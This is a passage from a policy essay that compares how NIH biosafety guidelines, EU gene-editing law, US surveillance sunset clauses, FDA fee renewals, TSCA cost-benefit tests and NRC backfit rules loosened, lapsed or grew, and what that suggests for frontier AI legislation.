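Some of the scientists who had organized Asilomar wanted to loosen the guidelines further. In 1981 the committee considered a proposal from David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to make them a voluntary code, with no penalties. It rejected the idea in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and to require advance review of certain experiments. The Office of Technology Assessment had already argued for keeping some rules, because they cost NIH only about $500,000 a year to run and abolishing them might lead states and cities to write their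 own.

The committee also took on new work as its original task shrank. It reviewed companies' plans for large-scale production, and by 1985 it had written guidelines for human gene therapy and went on to review proposed treatments case by case. The gene therapy work was meant to protect patients in medical trials, a different purpose from keeping bacteria inside laboratories. When a later NIH director tried to abolish the committee in 1996, objectors included the country's largest society of microbiologists. Rules can therefore loosen while the body that administers them takes on other things to regulate, which is partly what Higgs's ratchet would predict.

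### The bills that failed

Congress could have taken the decision away from NIH. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 bills on recombinant DNA between the first guidelines and the end of 1978, none of which became law. Some would only have set up a study commission, while others would have required licenses for research, with fines of up to $50,000 and possible prison terms.

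The best-known bill, Senator Edward Kennedy's, would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. The House bill was milder. Zimmerman's congressional staff memo, *The Recombinant DNA Act*, describes the act as a two-year interim measure to extend NIH's safety requirements to private research. Committees approved the Kennedy bill and a House bill, but neither reached a floor vote.

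The House measure would have expired and would mainly have covered more laboratories, so it is too simple to say that Congress nearly made strict rules permanent. Kennedy's bill is a better example of what scientists feared, because a licensing commission could have outlasted the evidence that justified it.

The bills' supporters disagreed about preemption, or whether federal rules should override local ones. Harvard wanted an override after Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of its research for seven months. According to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 article in Harvard's student newspaper, Harvard and two other universities formed a group called "Friends of DNA" and hired a lobbyist. Harvard withdrew its support from the House bill when an amendment weakened the override, which a later version restored. Kennedy wanted to let local governments set stricter standards. Maryland, New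 York and several cities passed their own laws.

### Why the rules loosened

NIH loosened the guidelines at least partly because the evidence was reassuring. Scientists had worked with K-12 for decades, and in June 1977 they pooled what they knew about it at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. NIH also ran an experiment in which researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into K-12. Mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus.

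But NIH had proposed looser rules in September 1977, before that experiment produced results. It did not publish a plan for a broader risk-assessment program until April 1979, three months after the first relaxation took effect. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, complained in 1978 that NIH was weakening the guidelines without scientific criteria. "There's only one way these restrictions are going, and that's down," he said. His complaint about criteria goes too far, because existing knowledge about K-12 was evidence too, but it is fair to say the first relaxation rested more on expert judgment than on new experiments. Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) rejects the idea that policy simply followed the science, since much uncertainty remained and governments had become more interested in biotechnology's commercial promise.

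Lobbying explains why the bills failed better than it explains why the guidelines were revised. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read parts of the proposed legislation, including the heavy penalties, and scientific organizations soon appealed to Congress. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reports that some of those who had first raised the alarm now believed the research was safe and were trying to head off Kennedy's strictest provisions. Environmentalists accused NIH of relaxing its rules to get ahead of Congress. The wish to do so may have made NIH hurry, but it can't explain why the revision started, because the committee began work a month before the first bill to regulate the research was introduced in that Congress.

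The guidelines' legal form also mattered. Because they were not a statute, the NIH director could exempt a strain of bacteria without asking Congress. But they had the same form from 1976 to 1978, when almost nothing changed, so form alone doesn't explain the loosening. NIH probably relaxed the rules because the evidence gave it a reason to, the failure of the bills left it free to, and the 1979 procedure let it act quickly. Walters notes that other industrialized countries loosened their rules at roughly the same time, so the American procedure probably affected how quickly the rules loosened more than whether they did. He estimates that Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by two or three years at most.

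NIH could enforce its guidelines through research funding, which governments can't do with AI developers. The federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, so scientists who broke the guidelines risked their grants. After UCLA researcher Martin Cline tried an unauthorized gene treatment on two patients in 1980, NIH penalized him through his funding. Walters asked in 2000 whether committees like NIH's still had a role once private spending on biomedical research clearly exceeded public spending. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so they could much more easily ignore guidelines that aren't backed by a statute.

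Evidence of safety also built up more easily in biology. Laboratories around the world used the same K-12 strain for decades, whereas AI developers replace their best models within months, and one model's safe record is weaker evidence that the next will be safe. An AI law could still include a similar exemption for older models that have proved harmless, but SB 53 has no way to grant one.

### Gene editing in the EU

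The EU put its rules on genetically modified organisms in legislation, and they have been much harder to loosen. A 2001 directive requires a risk assessment and authorization before anyone releases or sells such an organism, along with labeling and monitoring. It exempts organisms made by older methods of mutagenesis, which changes an organism's genes without adding foreign DNA. Breeders had long done this at random, using radiation or chemicals.

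Newer methods such as CRISPR can make a chosen change at a chosen place. A French farmers' union and eight other groups argued in court that newer forms of mutagenesis should not share the exemption. In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, agreed, ruling that the exemption covered only techniques with a long safety record (*Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). The court reasoned that the newer techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes and could produce new varieties far faster than the old methods, so exempting them would undermine the directive's aim of protecting health and the environment.

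The ruling settled how a law from 2001 applied to techniques its drafters had not seen. It also showed a weakness in exempting only old techniques, because a new one could not qualify until it had a long record, which the directive made slow and expensive to build. The directive did not let the Commission add techniques to the exemption by itself, unlike the AI Act, which lets it change the compute threshold.

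The EU needed new legislation to loosen its rules on genetically modified organisms. National governments asked for a study in 2019, and the Commission published it in 2021 and proposed a regulation in 2023. Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on June 17, 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to these rules in three decades.

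The regulation divides plants into two categories, according to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026). Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, the law treats it much like a conventional one, although seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use it. Parliament excluded plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides from this category. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes. These plants still need a risk assessment and authorization, and national governments can ban their cultivation.

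The line now depends mainly on how a plant's genes have changed instead of how breeders changed them. The equivalent for AI would be to replace a compute threshold, which measures how a developer made a model, with a test of what the model can do.

The regulation came into force on July 16, 2026, but does not apply until July 17, 2028, almost exactly ten years after the court's ruling. The European Commission says gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until then. The Commission must first write the detailed requirements for verifying category 1 plants, and on August 31, 2026, it invited the public to submit evidence by September 28.

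The comparison with NIH's quicker revisions does not cleanly show whether statutes are harder to loosen than guidelines, because the rules also differed in what they covered. The EU directive governs crops in open fields and food in shops, while the NIH guidelines mostly governed work inside laboratories. European lawmakers also had to satisfy farmers, organic producers and governments that disagreed about modified food. The loosening still covers only plants, and Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, note that the EU has no comparable route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

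## Sunset clauses in US surveillance law

European plant breeders needed new legislation because the old rules on gene editing stayed in force until lawmakers agreed to change them. A sunset clause reverses that default, so the law ends unless lawmakers renew it. Since 2001, Congress has put expiry dates on some of its most disputed surveillance powers. Two of them, section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act and section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), have together reached an expiry date 18 times. Both sections give powers to the government, whereas a frontier AI law mostly imposes duties on companies. But section 702 also requires companies to cooperate, and Congress has changed which companies it covers.

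### Who needs the votes

Opponents of a permanent federal law need the House, the Senate and the president to repeal it, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. If the law has an expiry date, its supporters need the same approval to renew it. Gersen (2007) notes in *Temporary Legislation* that expiring statutes make up a significant part of Congress's work, although scholars had paid little attention to their politics.

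Suppose the Senate and the president like a law as it is, and the House wants a narrower one. The House can't narrow a permanent law alone, but if the law expires in December, the House can refuse to renew it until the others accept a narrower version. It can demand a lot if expiry would hurt the Senate and the president badly and the House hardly at all, but its threat isn't credible if expiry would be a disaster for everyone. A chamber that wants a broader law can use expiry the same way, so a sunset clause limits scope creep only when those holding out want a narrower law.

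Gersen also thinks temporary laws suit newly recognized risks. Lawmakers who know little about a danger may overreact or underreact to it, and a second vote lets them correct this once they know more. Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, answers the common objection that expiry dates make the law uncertain. She argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society. She pairs sunset clauses with experimental rules, which also end after a fixed period but are meant to test an approach. In a later article on Uber, Airbnb and similar platforms, she adds that regulators should sometimes wait for more information about a new product before writing even temporary rules.

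Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers neither better information nor more flexibility. The first 12 years of Section 215 support her argument.

### Section 215 and the phone records

Before 2001, the FBI could use FISA to get records from only four kinds of business: transport and other common carriers, hotels, storage facilities and car rental firms. It needed specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. According to Liu's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (2021), section 215 extended this power to "any tangible thing". The FBI now only had to state that it wanted the records for a foreign intelligence, terrorism or espionage investigation. Congress set section 215 and 15 other surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

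When Congress finished its first review of the emergency powers in March 2006, it made 14 of the 16 permanent, which is close to what Higgs's ratchet would predict. Congress renewed Section 215 for another term, with new limits. The government now had to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an investigation, and companies could challenge an order in court.

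In the same year, the government began using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records listed the numbers, dates and lengths of calls but not what people said. Congress had added the word "relevant" to limit what the government could collect, but officials argued that the whole collection was relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere in it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, accepted this argument as the legal basis for the program.

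| Section 215 due to expire | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2005 | Extended it to February 3, 2006 | Unchanged |
| February 3, 2006 | Extended it to March 10, 2006 | Unchanged |
| March 10, 2006 | Renewed it to the end of 2009, with a relevance test and court challenges | Narrowed |
| December 31, 2009 | Extended it to February 28, 2010 | Unchanged |
| February 28, 2010 | Extended it to February 28, 2011 | Unchanged |
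| February 28, 2011 | Extended it to May 27, 2011 | Unchanged |
| May 27, 2011 | Extended it to June 1, 2015 | Unchanged |
| June 1, 2015 | Let it lapse for a day, then renewed it to December 15, 2019, without bulk collection | Narrowed |
| December 15, 2019 | Extended it to March 15, 2020 | Unchanged |
| March 15, 2020 | Passed no bill | Lapsed |

Congress extended section 215 four times between December 2009 and May 2011, while the public knew nothing of the bulk collection program. The Justice Department prepared classified papers about the program for members to read, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass them on to the rest of the House. The 2006 act had also ordered the department's inspector general to audit section 215, but the published audits did not describe the program. The "fire alarm" oversight described by McCubbins and colleagues depends on affected people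 knowing what an agency is doing, and almost none of them knew until Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents to journalists in June 2013.

The renewals gave the program some legal support. Courts often assume that when Congress renews a statute unchanged, it approves of how officials have interpreted that statute. The surveillance court relied on that assumption in 2013, but in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) a federal appeals court rejected it and held that section 215 had never authorized bulk collection. Stewart Baker, a lawyer quoted in Law360's *NSA Data Collection Ruling To Fuel Congressional Action* (2015), said that not every member of Congress had understood how the government was using the law in 2010 and 2011, but that this excuse would not work again because by 2015 everyone knew. The Congressional Research Service likewise warned in *The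 Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* that Congress might ratify the program if it now passed a "clean" renewal, one without changes.

Once the program was public, the expiry date helped bring about reform. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation (*PCLOB on NSA metadata collection*, 2014). Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, still wanted to extend section 215 unchanged. He could have kept a permanent law in place by refusing to schedule a vote, but section 215 was about to expire, so he needed a majority for a new bill. The only bill with enough support was the House's reform, the USA FREEDOM Act, which the Senate passed on June 2, 2015, a day after section 215 lapsed.

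The new law required the government to name a specific person, account, address or device, and to limit its collection accordingly. In terrorism cases, the government could also get a second set of call records. If Alice called Bob and Bob called Charles, an order naming Alice's number could produce records of both calls. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of records collected under this narrower program because phone companies had sent it data it had no authority to receive.

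Section 215 expired in March 2020 because Congress could not agree on the terms of a renewal. The digital rights group EFF recounts that the House passed a three-year extension with modest reforms just before the deadline. The Senate instead passed a 77-day extension the day after the power had expired, according to the Congressional Record (2020). In May the Senate approved its own version of the House bill, but the two chambers never reconciled the two versions. The law went back to its wording of October 25, 2001, the day before the PATRIOT Act became law. The lapse was only partial, because the government could still use the expired power for investigations that began before the deadline and for offenses committed before it.

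### Section 702 and the companies it covers

Under section 702, US communications companies must hand over the messages of foreigners abroad whom intelligence agencies have chosen as targets. The surveillance court approves general procedures for up to a year at a time, not individual targets. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from about 89,000 in 2013, although Congress did little in that time to change who could be a target. Agencies also collect Americans' messages to and from targets, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. Most of the fights over renewal have been about these searches.

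| Section 702 due to expire | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2012 | Renewed it to the end of 2017 | Unchanged |
| December 31, 2017 | Extended it to January 19, 2018 | Unchanged |
| January 19, 2018 | Renewed it to the end of 2023, with limits on FBI searches | Narrowed |
| December 31, 2023 | Extended it to April 19, 2024 | Unchanged |
| April 19, 2024 | Renewed it to April 20, 2026, covering more companies and purposes but with stricter search rules | Widened |
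| April 20, 2026 | Extended it to April 30 | Unchanged |
| April 30, 2026 | Extended it to June 12 | Unchanged |
| June 12, 2026 | Passed no bill | Lapsed |

The 2024 renewal, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, is the clearest case of Congress expanding a surveillance law when it was due to expire. The law had covered only businesses that provide communications or data services, and the surveillance court had ruled that one company fell outside that definition. Congress responded by adding any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. On its face, that could include a firm that maintains an office's routers. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists the exceptions: hotels and similar places, homes, community facilities,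 and restaurants and other food businesses.

Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the wording in a later bill, but Congress had not done so when the power came up for renewal in 2026. The new definition expanded the law's coverage in the way that opponents of frontier AI laws fear. The expiry date helped cause this expansion because supporters of the definition could attach it to a renewal bill that most members thought they had to pass.

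The act also let the government use section 702 to gather intelligence on the international drug trade and required procedures for vetting foreigners who want to travel to the United States. But it also limited surveillance. It banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, barred most FBI searches meant only to find evidence of crime, and required a supervisor or lawyer to approve most searches for Americans. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) count more than 50 reforms that strengthened civil liberties or improved the FBI's compliance. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, told Congress that the act had brought in "a dizzying range" of American companies and organizations.

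FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 act accounts for only part of the drop, because it wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already used. Goitein says the FBI failed to track all of its searches, so the true number may be much higher. Supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers mean, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026).

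In April 2026 President Trump asked for an 18-month renewal without reforms. Michigan Public (2026) reports that House leaders lost votes on that and on a five-year version, and that Congress extended the power for ten days. The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with heavier criminal penalties for abuse, but the bill faced trouble in the Senate. On April 30 Congress extended the power for only another six weeks. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that before that vote, Senator Ron Wyden obtained a promise that the government would declassify a secret surveillance court opinion within 15 days. The government had not published the opinion as of early December.

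A further extension failed in June with opposition from both parties. Gulf Times' *A key surveillance law is expiring* (2026) describes the fight at the time over Trump's choice of interim intelligence chief. Section 702 expired on June 12, but the surveillance did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force continue until they expire and companies must still obey them. The surveillance court reportedly approved a new one-year order in March, so the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

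A transition rule like this makes a lapse less dangerous, but it also reduces the pressure to act before the deadline. In November, five months after the expiry, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general were still asking Congress to restore the law, and members were discussing whether to add it to the annual defense bill. EFF and more than 25 other groups objected that using the defense bill would avoid a proper debate.

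The lapse could also weaken legal limits on surveillance. A week before the deadline, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to look for other ways to watch the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance. Such an order might not include section 702's restrictions on searches or its yearly court approval. Opponents who let a law expire need to know what powers the government would use in its place.

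### The best case for sunsets

Across both powers, Congress renewed the law unchanged on 12 of the 18 dates, narrowed it on three, widened it on one and let it lapse on two. This record looks worse than it is because nine of the 12 unchanged renewals were stopgaps of less than four months that gave negotiators more time. Without the stopgaps, Congress renewed the law unchanged on three of nine dates, the same number on which it narrowed the law. The 2024 renewal counts here as widening the law, but someone who gives more weight to the search rules could count it as narrowing.

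The timing of the renewals matters more than the totals. All three long renewals without changes, in 2010, 2011 and 2012, came before the Snowden leak. Since then, Congress has not extended either power by more than four months without changing the law. This supports the best argument for sunset clauses, that they force officials to explain what they are doing and bargain over it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has made most of its changes to section 702 when renewing it. Officials who need votes also have a reason to publish evidence. For example, the government has said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

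The record supports the claim that sunset clauses give legislators bargaining power better than the claim that they force disclosure. The most important disclosure about section 215 came from a leak, after four renewals during the secret program had failed to produce it. Months after Wyden's 2026 deal, the promised opinion had not been produced either. Legislators need to know what to ask for if they are to use the leverage a deadline gives them.

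An AI law has an advantage here because its main provisions are public and the companies it covers will complain loudly about its burdens. Legislators would have less information about whether it works. If those voting on a renewal of SB 53 could not see the confidential risk summaries that developers send the state, they would hear much more about the law's burdens than about the dangers it had uncovered.

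### Laws that lapsed by accident

An expiry date can also end a law that almost everyone supports. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required about 3,200 high-risk plants to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and attack. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program. Senate leaders tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected, and the program expired on July 28. Federal inspectors, who had been finding at least one security gap in more than a third of visits, could no longer make plants follow their security plans. Plants could no longer use the program to check workers against the government's terrorist watchlist. The chemical industry wanted the program back, but Congress had not restored it two years later.

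The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats with one another and the government. It expired on September 30, 2025, as the federal government shut down. Paul, by then chair of the Senate committee in charge of the act, had opposed renewing it without changes. Congress revived the act six weeks later in the bill that ended the shutdown, but only until January 30, 2026.

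No majority voted to end the law in either case. Renewing an expiring law takes floor time as well as votes, and one senator can use up a lot of floor time. A frontier AI law would probably be easier to end this way than the chemical program, because some of the companies it covers might want it to lapse. A lapse would cause complete under-coverage without any legislator having to defend a vote for it. Developers could stop reporting incidents and publishing safety frameworks the next day, possibly just as models were becoming more dangerous.

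### Renewals that add duties

Legislators can avoid accidental lapses by making expiry too disruptive to allow, as they did with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers and decide on new drugs faster. The FDA's power to collect these fees expires every five years, and without it the agency would have to lay off many reviewers. Congress has therefore renewed it every time, and members have used the renewal bills to pass other policies.

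The 2007 renewal let the FDA require safety studies after a drug was on sale and made companies publish the results of more clinical trials. In 2012 Congress added fees for generic drugs and a broader duty to warn of shortages. In 2017 it required companies to test some adult cancer drugs for use in children. Some additions helped companies. The 1997 renewal confirmed that the FDA could approve a drug based on one good trial with supporting evidence, and the 2012 one created a faster path for drugs that looked like breakthroughs. In September 2022 congressional leaders removed most of the extra policies to get the fees through on time. Congress passed many of them three months later in a spending bill.

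Many of these policies were sensible, and Congress might have passed some of them anyway. But the law grew despite its five-year expiry date, which guaranteed that a drug bill would reach the president every five years. Few subjects have such a regular bill, and anyone with a proposal on drugs could plan around it. If legislators had to renew a frontier AI law, the renewal bill would be an equally convenient place to add audits, or rules on chatbots and children. These additions would be duty growth or purpose growth, and they could pass without a separate vote.

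### What the states found

American states have tried sunsets on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within five years. These laws usually set agencies and licensing boards to expire every four to 12 years. Before each expiry date, legislative staff or state auditors study the agency or board and recommend ending, changing or keeping it.

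By 1990, about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Reviews took a lot of staff time and seldom led legislatures to abolish anything large. Colorado's first round covered 13 agencies and cost far more than it saved, because the few boards the legislature abolished had tiny budgets. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded in the 1990s that sunset provisions had not been very effective and would probably do little to slow the growth of statutes, agencies and regulations.

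Texas has done better, abolishing about 40 agencies and merging or transferring about 50 more since 1977 after reviews by a permanent sunset commission. The commission estimates that its work has saved or raised about $1 billion since the 1980s, many times what the reviews cost. Most agencies survive, but rarely unchanged, because the legislature has enacted about 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* suggests that the number of agencies ended may be the wrong test of sunset review. It describes the review as a bargaining tool that gives the legislature influence over what an agency does by making its threat to veto the agency credible.

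The Texas commission also addresses Kysar's objection, because it publishes a staff report and hears from the public before the legislature votes. Some federal AI bills now include expiry dates, and their drafters could require a similar review a year before expiry, with access to companies' confidential reports. They could also let existing safety duties continue for six months if Congress misses the deadline. This would protect the public from an accidental lapse, but it would weaken the bargaining position of companies that wanted a narrower law.

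## Cost-benefit tests in chemical and nuclear regulation

A cost-benefit test makes a regulator justify each new rule, instead of having lawmakers justify the whole law every few years, as a sunset clause does. Congress wrote a demanding test into the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), and over the next forty years the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the act to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, adopted a milder test for itself in the 1980s. It has kept adding requirements since then, though not all that its staff wanted.

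### The asbestos ban

Under the 1976 act, EPA could restrict a chemical already on the market only if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk." It then had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements." Its options ranged from warning labels to a total ban. Courts had to set aside any rule that lacked "substantial evidence," a stricter standard than they apply to most regulations.

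EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it issued a rule to ban almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less.

Companies and trade groups sued, and three judges on the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic and that EPA could use the act against a danger found in many industries, but they objected to how the agency had justified the ban.

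EPA had compared only two scenarios, no further regulation and no asbestos manufacturing. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in timing. The judges held that EPA should have started with the least burdensome option, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved to a stricter one only if the milder one left too much risk. A ban was the strictest option, so it needed the most proof. To justify one, EPA therefore had to estimate how many people would die under several milder rules that it did not want to issue.

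The judges also criticized the arithmetic. Because EPA had discounted future costs, they wanted it to discount future lives saved too, starting when an illness appears rather than when a worker breathes in the fibers. This matters a lot for a slow-acting carcinogen, because at 3% a year, a death 30 years away counts as about 0.4 of a death today. EPA had also counted only the lives it would save through 2000 and treated any later ones as "unquantified benefits." The judges said these benefits could tip a close case but could not be "a trump card" that justified any cost.

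They then went through EPA's own estimates product by product:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

The judges concluded that EPA had "basically ignored the cost side." These figures make the rule as a whole look worse than it was. EPA's totals work out to roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, because brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the ban would prevent, at a comparatively low cost. EPA had also left some uses, such as rocket engines, out of the ban, partly because banning products with no good substitute would be so expensive. Resources' *When Is a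 Life Too Costly to Save?*, a statistical study of the agency's regulations, found that EPA was less likely to choose a standard that cost more and more likely to choose one that saved more lives. The agency did weigh costs, but for some products it accepted far higher costs per life than the judges thought reasonable.

The judges' best objection was that EPA had declined to estimate how many people would die from the materials that replaced asbestos, some of which also caused cancer. An engineering study commissioned by EPA had warned that non-asbestos brakes might be less safe on older cars designed for asbestos ones. The judges were tempted to uphold the ban on asbestos brakes, but would not do so without an estimate of the extra road deaths. Regulators have reason to estimate such harms even if they reject cost-benefit analysis, because a ban can make people less safe if the substitutes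 are more dangerous.

### Five chemicals in forty years

About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when EPA began reviewing new ones under the act. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2005 that EPA had used its main power to restrict five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. They were PCBs (which Congress had ordered it to ban in the act), aerosol propellants that damage the ozone layer, dioxin in certain wastes, asbestos, and a chromium compound used in cooling systems. EPA added no others before Congress amended the act in 2016.

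Rothschild (2024), a law professor, writes that EPA never again sought to ban an existing chemical under the act after the 1991 ruling. That claim doesn't hold after the amendments, and it is slightly wrong for the earlier period too, because EPA proposed a ban on small lead fishing sinkers in 1994 but never finalized it.

People have argued since the ruling about whether to blame the statute or the agency. Rothschild reports that some EPA staff and environmental groups blamed the cost-benefit requirement. The ruling alone can't explain the low total, because EPA issued all five restrictions in the 15 years before it, which was already a slow pace. But EPA also gave up early. The judges sent the rule back for more work and strongly suggested that a ban on asbestos brakes for new cars could survive if the agency first considered milder options, but EPA never did that work.

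The test prevented scope creep, since EPA could hardly expand a power it rarely used, but it also led to severe under-coverage. EPA did not issue another broad asbestos rule until 2024, 45 years after it started work on the first. By then American manufacturers had abandoned most uses of asbestos, partly because of lawsuits from sick workers.

### What Congress changed, and what a court put back

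The 2016 amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA must now decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering costs and, if it is, restrict the chemical enough to remove that unreasonable risk. It must also evaluate the most worrying chemicals on a schedule. EPA still has to consider costs, benefits and alternatives when it chooses among restrictions, and courts still require substantial evidence.

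EPA used the new law in 2024 to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that US companies still import. *Asbestos at the Fifth Circuit* (Gelman, 2026) describes a June hearing at which the court heard challenges to the ban from the chemical industry and from public health groups. The judges spent part of the hearing asking whether the challengers had a right to sue, according to *5th Circ. Probes Standing In Challenge To EPA Asbestos Rule* (Martínez, 2026).

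On September 15, 2026, the same court struck down another of the new rules, this one on methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes have killed workers. In 2020, EPA had found that 47 of the chemical's 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk and six did not (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). It later replaced those findings with a single finding for the whole chemical. The 2024 rule banned 40 uses and allowed 13 under strict controls, including an average limit of 2 parts per million over a working day (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The federal workplace safety limit is 25 parts per million.

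In *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the court held that EPA must show an unreasonable risk for each use. It also rejected the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Most importantly for cost-benefit tests, it read "to the extent necessary" as a limit on how strict EPA could be. Congress had deleted "least burdensome," but the court found a similar but weaker limit in the remaining words. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to affect the whole program, because EPA will need stronger evidence to set aside information that industry submits.

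Courts can also use the substantial evidence standard against a lenient regulator. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* notes that another appeals court sent back a rule on a flame retardant because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some kinds of exposure unregulated.

In January 2026, House Republicans proposed restoring more of the old law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would have EPA "minimize, to the extent reasonably feasible," a chemical's risk instead of ending it. It would also require EPA to choose cost-effective restrictions that do not create greater risks elsewhere, which would write the 1991 court's point about substitutes into the statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* called the standard workable. Republicans and Democrats disagreed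 sharply over the draft at a hearing that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026).

The Senate's draft, which *Proposed TSCA Amendments* dates to February 26, concentrated on new chemicals. Congress then put off both drafts. Drafters had hoped to attach their changes to the renewal of EPA's power to charge companies fees under the act, much as members of Congress do with the FDA's drug fees. That power was due to expire in September, and Congress extended it only to December 11 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). In November, Aidala thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes (2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*).

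### The backfit rule

A backfit is a new requirement that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already approved, such as a change to the plant's equipment or procedures. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC imposed many backfits, and plant owners complained that they could not tell what the agency would require next. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that limited its own power to impose backfits.

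The main test has hardly changed. Under the current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the NRC must produce a "systematic and documented analysis" before it imposes a backfit. It must find that the change would substantially increase overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, so a tiny gain in safety fails even if it costs little. It must also find that the added protection justifies the direct and indirect costs to the plant.

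The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the 1985 version, and a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in 1987. The court held that the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public whatever the cost. The NRC may weigh costs only when it requires safety beyond that level. The 1985 rule was so vague that the agency could have used it to consider costs in both situations.

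The NRC's 1988 version made the division explicit, and the same court upheld it the next year. A backfit needs no cost-benefit analysis if the plant needs it for adequate protection, if the NRC is changing its view of what protection is adequate, or if the change brings the plant into line with its license or existing rules. The staff must still write down the purpose of the change and why an exception applies, according to NRC guidance.

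These exceptions let the NRC skip the test when it considers a risk serious enough. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, it ordered every plant to prepare portable pumps, generators and other equipment for a long loss of power. It classed the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to prove that the benefits exceeded the cost.

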